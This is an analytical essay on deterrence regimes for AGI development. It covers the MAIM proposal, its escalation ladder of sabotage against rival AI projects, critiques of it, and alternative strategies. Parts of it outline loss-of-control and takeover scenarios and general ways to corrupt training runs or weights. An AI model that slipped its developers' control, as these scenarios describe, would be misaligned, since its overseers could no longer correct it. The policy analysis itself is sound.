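# Deterrence regimes for AGI development

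## Deterrence and frontier AI projects: the basic ideas

In a deterrence regime for AGI development, states discourage one another from racing toward very advanced AI by threatening to disable any project that could upset the balance of power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it. The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

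The threats would target frontier AI projects, which are organized efforts by companies or states to build the most capable AI systems. A state might fear a rival's project for two reasons. The project could succeed and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could resist, even one with nuclear weapons. Or it could end in loss of control, with an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. A project is a destabilizing AI project from a rival state's point of view if that state fears it for either reason.

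Most of the terms used to discuss such threats come from the study of nuclear weapons, where several of them have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

### Deterring and compelling

Freedman, in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021), defines deterrence as A persuading B not to take some step by convincing B that the likely costs will exceed the gains. The idea is older than nuclear weapons. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham applied it to criminals, assuming they would weigh the punishment against the proceeds.

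To deter B, A's threat must be credible, meaning that B must think A both able and willing to carry it out. If B doubts this, the threat fails, however firmly A means it. The threat also needs a red line, the act or threshold that will trigger a response, and A must be able to see when B crosses it. Deterrence fails if A does not notice what B is doing until B has done it, which is a real danger when the act is a research program inside a closed building.

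There are two ways to change B's calculation, and their names come from Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. An army that can stop an invasion at the border deters by denial, because the invader expects to gain nothing. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of harm elsewhere, such as economic sanctions or the destruction of cities, and does not make the act itself less likely to succeed. NATO, the Western alliance, relied on both in the Cold War. Its ground forces were smaller than those of the Soviet bloc, so American nuclear weapons had to support the denial threat as well as the punishment threat, as Biddle explains in *Coercion Theory* (2020).

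Strategists have generally trusted denial more than punishment. Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, reviews the older studies in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018) and explains that troops in an invader's path leave little doubt that the defender will resist, whereas an aggressor may convince itself that the defender won't carry out a threatened punishment.

The same division applies to AI. Threatening to ruin a rival's training run is denial, while threatening to black out its cities if it finishes the run is punishment. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a plan can shift from denial to punishment if sabotage would only delay a project, because the state then has to threaten harm to things unrelated to AI as well, which raises the danger of a wider conflict. Denial usually means defending one's own territory or an ally's,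 but denying a rival its AI project means damaging something inside the rival's territory.

Deterrence keeps someone from starting an action. In 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, including stopping what they have already begun. Biddle gives the example of the Suez crisis of 1956, when President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations in Egypt.

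Compellence is harder than deterrence, for reasons that Biddle draws from Schelling and later writers. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target has no reason to act, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply. The target must also believe that the pain will end if it gives in. And it has to give in visibly, whereas a government deterred from attacking can save face because it looks the same from outside as one that never meant to attack. The political scientist Alexander Downes, whom Biddle cites, reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Nobody can estimate a comparable figure for deterrence with much confidence, because when an attack does not happen, there is no record of why.

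Threatening a rival to keep it from beginning fully automated AI research is deterrence, provided nobody has begun. Threatening it to make it shut down a project it is already running is compellence, which on Downes's figure will fail more often than it works. A threat's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether a state draws its red line at work its rival has yet to begin or at work already under way.

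Schelling distinguished both kinds of threat from brute force, in which a state takes or destroys what it wants whatever the victim chooses. A maiming attack, which is any sabotage or force intended to disable a rival's AI project, is brute force if it works. Deterrence comes from the rival's expectation of the attack. A regime that often has to carry out its threats is deterring poorly, even if each attack succeeds.

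### Striking first

*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, follows scholars in distinguishing pre-emptive from preventive attacks, although everyday English uses "pre-emptive" for almost any first strike. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A preventive attack answers a threat that may arise later, usually because the balance of power is shifting against the attacker, who prefers to fight sooner. The classic example is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility.

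Nearly every attack on an AI project would be preventive by this test, because the feared system does not exist yet and its owner may never use it as a weapon. A government that thought a rival was days from superintelligence would very likely still call its strike pre-emptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 had already stretched the word "preemption" to cover strikes against threats that were not imminent. *Striking First* treats the two kinds of attack as ends of a continuum, which seems the sensible way to handle the AI cases that fall in between.

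Three more ideas explain why nuclear powers have had reason not to strike first.

A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. In the mid-1950s, analysts at RAND showed that a well-designed surprise attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave the opponent unable to retaliate. Both superpowers wanted forces that would survive such an attack. Freedman credits the solution mainly to submarines carrying ballistic missiles, which an attacker could not reliably find. Once each side could ruin the other even after being hit, neither could win. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, and the name MAIM is modeled on it.

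Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Schelling saw that fear alone could undermine it, because if each side suspects that the other is about to fire, each has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, stresses that a perceived advantage in striking first is enough to destabilize a crisis, whether or not the advantage is real. For example, a land-based missile with several warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all its warheads by hitting one silo. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 therefore supported putting a single warhead on each intercontinental missile to weaken the incentive to shoot first.

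Analysts have tried to calculate this incentive. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the harm a country would expect to suffer if it struck first with the harm it might suffer if it waited and was struck. Acton considers such models useful but incomplete. They include silo hardness and missile accuracy but leave out bad advice, emotion and misread signals, which matter at least as much when a leader has an hour to decide. Those omissions would matter for AI too, where even the hardware side of the calculation is unsettled.

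An escalation ladder is a list of responses ordered from mild to severe, with each step called a rung. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND in the 1950s, drew up the most famous one, with 44 rungs, in 1965. The Harvard Crimson (1965) described it as rising from an "ostensible crisis," in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war," in which a country fires everything it has. According to Freedman in Prospect, nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, and nearly thirty distinct ways of using them follow. Kahn wanted to show that a war could grow in stages, with chances to stop along the way. An earlier school of thought held that any serious fighting between the superpowers would soon get out of control. Freedman finds that outcome much easier to imagine than controlled escalation, and thinks fear of it helped keep the peace.

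### What there is to attack

A frontier AI project uses electricity and data to produce a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system if they have enough chips.

A training run produces the weights, which start out close to random. Software feeds the model a batch of data, such as text with the next word hidden, and the model makes a prediction. The software measures the error, calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. A large run repeats this for each new batch, an enormous number of times, on many thousands of specialized AI chips working in step and constantly exchanging results. Engineers monitor the error as it falls and save copies of the weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if a fault occurs.

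An attacker can target each ingredient. The chips sit in data centers, which need a steady supply of power and elaborate cooling because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Hendrycks and colleagues list cooling systems, nearby power plants and the factories that make the chips among the possible targets. They also list people, since a rival's intelligence service might bribe or blackmail a researcher or engineer into tampering with the work. Someone who corrupts the training code or data can spoil the resulting model without a physical attack. A rival can also steal, alter or delete the model's weights.

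These parts differ greatly in how fast a project can recover them. Chips, buildings and power equipment are physical and slow to replace. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and much of the production is in Taiwan. The large transformers that feed electricity to heavy users can take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium because they are scarce objects with a physical location, which lets governments count them and restrict who gets them. They add that leading AI companies spend far more on compute, the processing power that chips supply, than on researchers or data, and they report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its score on standard tests. This correlation suggests that losing chips would harm a project more than losing any other part, though it does not prove that a project that loses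 half its chips loses half its ability.

Weights, code and data are files, so a company can keep copies in several cities and lose none of them if one data center is destroyed. Stealing a system gives the thief a copy but doesn't take it away from the owner. Corrupting a training run may not end it either because, as MIRI observes, developers who discover the damage can go back to an earlier saved version. If they save a copy every day and notice the tampering after two weeks, they lose about two weeks of work, plus whatever time they spend looking for the cause. An attacker who wants to do lasting harm has to stay hidden for longer, keep coming back, or attack the hardware.

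A project cannot restore an experienced researcher from a backup, and researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. Methods spread this way even when the files are secure.

### Intelligence recursion

Whether delaying a rival by two weeks, or even six months, is worth the risk of sabotage depends on how much AI progress can happen in that time. The idea of intelligence recursion is directly relevant to that question.

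An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors. It differs from even heavy use of AI as a research assistant because no human has to take part. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. If its owner made 10,000 copies, they could in theory do the work of a million human researchers working around the clock.

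The paper assumes that overall progress would then be only ten times faster, not a million times, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. It does not derive the figure of ten from the other two numbers. It is plausible that progress would speed up much less than research labor grows, because research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and additional researchers do not add chips. The copies also need hardware to run on, so the recursion would depend on the same data centers as the training runs before it.

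Even the modest figure would give one state a large lead over its rival. If two states are level and one starts a recursion while the other carries on as before, after six months the first will have made five years of progress at the old rate and the second half a year's. The first state's lead will be four and a half years and still growing. The same speed would make loss of control more likely, because the people responsible for the project would have weeks to study changes that used to take years. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control is the default outcome of a recursion run at full speed.

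A state that expects this from its rival has a reason to act early. But quiet sabotage may delay a project too little to matter, and an attack heavy enough to end one would probably destroy valuable property in a nuclear-armed state. It is therefore unclear whether threats against AI projects can keep rivals out of a dangerous race without causing the war they are meant to prevent.

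## The case for mutual threats of sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that threats of sabotage can hold off a dangerous race, and that states need no treaty to get started. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, when the paper came out. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is their strategy for dealing with rival great powers. The rest of the paper's strategy concerns keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

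Hendrycks and colleagues were writing partly against a 2024 proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence first. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks objects that the plan depends on a large lead over China, which America can't count on. He also says nobody could hide such a project, because satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities it would rule out and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

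### From danger to restraint

A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could threaten every other state's survival. Hendrycks gives the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent, which would expose the submarines that second strikes depend on, and a breakthrough in missile defense, which would let its owner shoot down whatever a rival fired back. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put more weight on the pace of weapons development than on any single weapon, because a country with vastly better AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Promises would not help much, since, as they point out, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

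A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everybody, including its allies. Hendrycks notes that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he ranks as the three most cited AI researchers, all think developers might lose control of an intelligence recursion.

A developer will find it hard to reassure rivals, because it is bad for them whether the developer loses control of a superintelligence or uses it to dominate them. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a project reaches superintelligence at 30 percent. Better safety work makes loss of control less likely but successful domination more likely by the same amount, so the rival still faces a 30 percent chance of one or the other. The rival may well prefer foreign domination to extinction, so the safety work is worth something to it, but not enough to make the project acceptable. Changing who owns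 the system might make it acceptable. Hendrycks thinks states could accept a multilateral project with clear sharing of the benefits, but only much later.

So states have reason to stop one another's projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states can. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja judge the supply chain for the best chips so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Security at the companies is weak. According to Hendrycks, China could see almost everything going on at the leading American labs with a single "zero-day" (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in Slack, the workplace messaging service. China could also pressure Chinese researchers at those labs through their families at home. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so engineers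 may mistake sabotage for bad luck.

The owner of an AI project has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one, and this takes time and money the owner would rather spend on getting ahead.

A would-be monopolist holds back if it expects rivals to disable its expensive project before completion. This is deterrence by denial, and it requires only that each state recognize the position it is in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat alone could be enough. They hope for a standoff that postpones superintelligence while states keep competing in other areas, such as robotics, AI chips and drones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, adds that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas racing requires a state to speed up its own development.

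### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs. A state would escalate only as far as necessary, rather than going straight from suspicion to launching missiles.

| Rung | What the state does | When it would go this far |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what a rival is building, and where | Routinely |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, so that the model turns out badly | Once it knows what to target |
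| Overt cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or nearby power plants | When secrecy limits it too much |
| Physical strikes | Attacks data centers or power plants with missiles or other force | If cyberattacks fail |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | In dire circumstances |

The important changes come when a state gives up secrecy, when it starts destroying buildings and perhaps killing people, and when the fighting spreads beyond AI. A government that discovers a spy in its AI program can respond in familiar ways, such as expulsions and protests, but it has no comparable routine for responding to an attack that burns down a data center.

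Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary ("pretty needless," as Hendrycks puts it in the interview), since a state can disable the power plant beside a data center instead. But these levels of escalation are less distinct than this suggests, because a plant that powers a data center may also power a city, and people who lose their heating in winter may not care much whether a hacker or a missile was responsible.

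### Keeping the standoff stable

The nuclear powers found that they had to maintain their standoff deliberately, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of MAIM. They want states to begin by clarifying the escalation ladder, so that each side knows the other is ready to sabotage a destabilizing AI project, and roughly how. Then, if a cooling system fails during a crisis, the victim is less likely to mistake a limited attack on its AI project for the start of a general war.

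They also want states to get better at spying on AI projects and at disabling them with cyberattacks. They think this would improve stability, because a government with no good cyber option might feel that it has to resort to bombing.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote places, with their own power supply nearby, to keep the damage from any attack away from people. Hendrycks takes the idea from "city avoidance", the Cold War policy of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities.

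Companies would probably dislike a ban on hardening most. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, because a project that is about to become invulnerable gives rivals a reason to attack before the work is finished. Even a rumor of such work could alarm them. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to computer security, and doubts that American labs should try to make themselves secure against foreign intelligence services. He thinks they would have to dismiss their Chinese staff or require security clearances for everyone, and would lose years of progress. If they succeeded, the standoff would become less stable. *Against racing to AGI* supports this claim about stability. If projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

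Criminals can use many of the same weaknesses as foreign intelligence services. Labs would need security good enough to keep out a criminal gang but poor enough to let in a foreign intelligence service. That level of security seems hard to maintain for long, because tools and techniques pass from governments to criminals.

Deterrence works on governments that want to survive, but it may not work on a terrorist group or a reckless regime. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chip controls to deal with part of this problem. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, which cost more than $30,000 each, and stop smugglers, so that only states with something to lose can run a destabilizing AI project. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither gains if terrorists acquire an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses.

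Inspections would reduce the danger of attacking the wrong building. From outside, a data center that serves an ordinary chatbot may look like one that is training the next frontier system. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage has leverage to demand inspections, and a rival with nothing to hide has a reason to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits, without revealing trade or military secrets. They admit that this is speculative. They also propose joint off-switches, which would let states halt a project without attacking it.

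### Whether this is already the situation

MAIM combines a claim that rivals would already disable any state's bid for AI dominance with a recommendation that states preserve this situation and make it safer. A reader could accept either without the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues vary in how strongly they claim that MAIM describes the present. They write in the abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, in the summary that states are "already approaching" it, and in an appendix of questions and answers only that such a dynamic "may soon exist". They also deny in the appendix that they advocate attacks. Their wording about sabotage changed between versions. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an earlier version of the summary, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while the revised paper says that they may threaten to do so.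 Hendrycks was more cautious still when talking to Frazier and colleagues. He told them that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet.

The cautious versions fit the evidence better. In early 2025 the great powers could surely spy on one another's AI companies, and could probably damage some of them. But deterrence also requires the other side to expect an attack, and by Hendrycks's own account China had not begun to think in those terms. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. That seems a sensible assumption for a planner, but it is not evidence of what China would do. The French technology site Developpez.com reported in September 2026 that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wanted Washington to plan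 cyberattacks and strikes on Chinese data centers, though he called strikes the most dangerous option.

The recommendation depends heavily on whether states will sabotage one another's projects anyway. If they will, it makes sense to agree on an escalation ladder and move the data centers away from cities. If they won't, a government that announces its readiness to attack and builds the tools to do it may create the danger it meant to manage.

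### The reply to critics

By September 2025, critics of MAIM included the political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, David Abecassis of MIRI, and the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them in an essay. Khoja, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks the essay may argue the case better than the original paper.

Wildeford and Delaney had argued that MAIM compares poorly with nuclear deterrence, in part because states could not rely on retaliation or be sure who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is preemption, not retaliation. A state acts when it sees a rival's project as an imminent threat, as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. By the usual definitions most such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive, but in either case a state that acts first does not need forces that can survive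 an attack. However, Hendrycks and Khoja do not address retaliation by the victim, which, if nuclear-armed, would still have its missiles after losing its data centers.

MAIM does not need attribution either, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, even if it doesn't know who the saboteur would be. This argument holds for deterrence by denial. But Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states should respond to a determined rival with escalating interventions, to communicate "rising discomfort" and show that worse may follow. Sabotage that passes for a software fault can't communicate this, and a government that detects an attack without knowing its source can't tell whose objections it has to meet. A state may therefore have to choose between an attack that is hard to trace and one that sends a warning.

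Rehman and colleagues raised the harder problem that the threat may not be severe enough to deter. Suppose a state thinks rivals have a 90 percent chance of stopping its project. Holding back guarantees that it won't have superintelligence, while going ahead gives it a one in ten chance of dominance and otherwise leaves it roughly where it would have been anyway, minus the money it spent. Abecassis similarly doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a dedicated rival.

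Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state would press on at all costs if it foresaw the whole series of responses, but they argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that did. If rivals tie their worst threats to the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose safer and slower ones. It also has to spend money on protection instead of research. And if it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate after repeated warnings, other states learn what kind of rival they face and can consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

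These are real benefits, but they fall short of the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe in the original paper. A state that slows its rival by a year gains only a year, and probably uses up some of its ways into the rival's systems. The "sober next steps" presumably include the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, so a regime that fails to deter a determined state could still end in the strikes it was supposed to make unnecessary.

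Supporters and critics of these threats also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues describe the threat to sabotage another country's AI project as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance is coercive and that threatening to sabotage the attempt is self-defense. They concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp what it could do, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. Until norms do change, a state that attacks a foreign company's data center is likely to be seen as the aggressor.

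At the most general level, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers present in any race to superintelligence. They accept that states may act too early on poor intelligence and that a sudden breakthrough may catch states off guard. But they say governments would have the same fears without MAIM, and no agreed escalation ladder or inspections to restrain them. Some states might even prefer outright war. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, whose AI program is weak and which might see no other option if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt their development.

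This is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world in which no state objects to a rival building superintelligence. It does not show whether MAIM is safer than the alternatives, because the regime would also lead states to build more cyberweapons for use against AI projects and to leave their own projects exposed. Whether MAIM would make an early or mistaken attack less likely depends on how much the escalation ladder and the inspections help. Hendrycks and Khoja give reasons to expect that they would help, but do not estimate how much.

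### Schmidt in 2026

Schmidt's later remarks fit awkwardly with the paper, though they do not retract it. In a conversation at the Abundance Summit, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March, he said he wanted the United States to do whatever it took to win the AI race and was not suggesting slowing anything down. Wanting to win is compatible with the competitive part of the 2025 strategy, and much of the conversation was about robots and electricity. He also thought nothing like an intelligence recursion was happening yet, so he may have seen no reason for sabotage at that point.

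His comment that AI progress is "not stoppable or controllable by any government" is harder to reconcile with MAIM, which relies on governments being able to stop one another's most dangerous projects. He did not mention MAIM in the conversation. He expected the United States and China to come together after a disaster, which he hoped would be small, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Their leaders would meet despite "brutal competition" because they would see that they faced the same danger.

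## Three rival strategies: resilience, an early halt, and keeping the lead

People who reject MAIM disagree about what should replace it. Some want governments to stop threatening one another's AI projects and to make their own countries harder to hurt. Some would halt frontier AI development before it becomes dangerous, and use force against anyone who continues. Others want the United States to stay ahead and to punish anyone who attacks its projects.

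### Resilience and restraint

Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, published one of the earliest criticisms of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, on March 13, 2025. Mazarr later summarized their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). They argued that the threat is hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The threat also gives a state a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could then prevent the attack. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which a misreading could start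 a war.

The objection about targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have smaller attacks in mind, such as disabling the power plant beside one data center. The worry about misreading applies to small attacks too, because a government still has to decide when to launch them.

Mazarr bases his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. He also expects that when AI does make real discoveries, people will need years to validate them and manufacture anything from them. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one state gains control over the rest, so no rival will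 be forced to choose between attacking and submitting.

He is more worried about a series of separate incidents, in which someone uses AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. Rival governments would be responsible for few of these, so bombing their data centers would not help much.

Mazarr recommends four policies for the United States. The first is to promise, as formal doctrine, not to attack China's AI projects, and to seek the same promise in return. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks they could build on them, for example by working together against terrorists who want AI-designed biological weapons. The second is to learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, which he expects to matter more in time than reports on foreign armies. The third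 is to keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind. The fourth and most important is to build resilience, both by hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating the AI industry's facilities and by preparing the whole country through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice in working with damaged systems.

Much of this is worth doing whatever happens. Better cybersecurity helps against criminals, foreign spies and runaway AI systems, and a government can start improving it without knowing how close its rival is to superintelligence. RAND analysts wrote in July 2026 that resilience could also be a competitive advantage, because companies and countries that cope well with AI accidents will do better if accidents become common.

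The promises are harder to reconcile with the protection. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its posture, but a government that hides its data centers can't reassure a rival by showing them. If both countries followed his advice, each would try to learn everything about the other's AI projects while concealing its own.

Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most directly about hardening. Hendrycks thinks a project that is about to become invulnerable invites attack, while Mazarr thinks a project that is already hard to destroy removes the temptation to attack. Both could be right, since the danger Hendrycks describes exists while the protection is being built and Mazarr's benefit comes afterward. On the gradual path Mazarr expects, states would have time to finish the protection, but they might not if AI systems began to do ten years of research in one year. Mazarr accepts that a single,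 profound threshold could change everything, though he sees no sign that either government expects one soon.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try not to rely on a forecast. In nuclear planning, a country that rides out an attack absorbs it and responds afterward. They want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes. They think the main danger comes from an all-out race, which states enter because they expect whoever gets AGI first to keep an overwhelming advantage. Their strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow AI down, is to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain little by attacking it, and to develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as rivals invent them.

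According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), their case against racing is that it depends on too many things going right. The United States has to get to AGI first, the benefits have to come quickly, they have to last, rivals must not attack in the meantime, and society has to cope with the disruption. Each of these is plausible, but a strategy that needs all of them is fragile. If each of the five had an independent 80 percent chance of coming true, all five would come true only about a third of the time.

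The reviewer also reports that Frelinger and Mueller would set up a Strategic AI Response Agency, to speed up work on countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI, to watch for dangerous foreign uses. The reviewer doubts that this would be cheap and raises a more serious problem. If AI systems improve themselves very fast, a rival could produce new weapons faster than any agency could counter them, and a country that survived the first year might only have delayed its defeat. This objection is strong if a lead in AI can cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons; otherwise, those weapons still protect the slower country while it catches up.

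In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mueller had already described three ways a state can avert attacks on its AGI projects. It can protect them so that attacks look likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals something, such as transparency or shared technology, that makes leaving the projects alone more attractive. Mazarr relies mainly on protection and reassurance. He also wants to keep the ability to retaliate after an attack, but not to use it as a standing threat against AI research.

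### An early halt, backed by force

Resilience is little use against a disaster that nobody survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. In his 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that governments should stop large training runs everywhere, and that countries that signed a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to make large training runs less likely.

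Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes is less reckless than it sounds if his premise is true. A nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but some people would probably survive it, so anyone who thinks a rogue training run will very likely cause human extinction should accept a small risk of nuclear war to stop it. Anyone who thinks extinction is far less likely, or that the run is nowhere near dangerous, has no such reason. Governments would therefore have to share Yudkowsky's view of the danger before this argument could persuade them to support airstrikes.

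David Abecassis took up the question of how such threats could work in the essay on refining MAIM that MIRI published in April 2025. He drew seven conditions for successful deterrence from earlier writing on the subject:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
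4. It can credibly carry out its threat.
5. It is credibly willing to.
6. The threat outweighs what the other state stands to gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is its red line, because AI systems take over AI research gradually and outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest threatening sabotage to get inspections, which he finds circular. A state that can't see when a rival crosses the line can't credibly threaten to respond, so it can't use that threat to get inspectors in. It would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI.

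His doubts about whether sabotage would deter a dedicated rival come under the sixth condition. He is less sure about the seventh. Leaders who dislike risk might give up a project they expected rivals to wreck, even if the possible gains were enormous. But private companies do most of the work on frontier AI, and a government may let them press on because it fears that interfering would lose it the race.

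He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the large concentrations of compute that frontier AI requires. Other states can observe these more easily than progress in research, and denying a rival the hardware leaves a wider margin for error than trying to stop a system that already exists. However, people would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

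Such a line would meet the first two conditions better than MAIM's does. But companies are already making advanced chips and filling data centers with them, so threatening a rival to make it stop would be compellence, which usually fails. Governments would have a much better chance if the main powers first agreed on the limits and then threatened only those who broke them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafted an agreement of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips carry out. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were near the frontier in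 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have banned training either. People could keep using existing AI systems.

The draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone who stayed within the limit could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban, but with 16 H100s it would take about two years at full rated speed, or about four at half that speed, which is more realistic.

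Limits on hardware would not hold for long without limits on research, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over two years, low enough to escape the outright ban. They would therefore ban research that advances frontier AI, a step they dislike but call necessary. They think this ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

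The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and countries could then escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. The first article commits members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development in non-member countries. Members would also deny those countries AI chips. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so accusers would not have to prove intent. A separate article covers what the draft calls Protective Actions, and a dispute process is meant to minimize unnecessary ones.

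These provisions look strongest against a third country, because few governments could build a frontier AI project if the United States and China both opposed it. The provisions look much weaker if one of those two countries cheats, because it could veto any action by the council. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats. The halt would then work much like MAIM, but with a clearer red line and more time to respond.

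Scher and colleagues give good reasons why smaller steps would not achieve what they want. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They argue against waiting until AI looks more dangerous, since nobody can reliably predict when a new system will acquire a dangerous ability, and once such a system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. They also reject relying on resilience, because some weapons that AI makes possible, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could strike before the defenses were ready.

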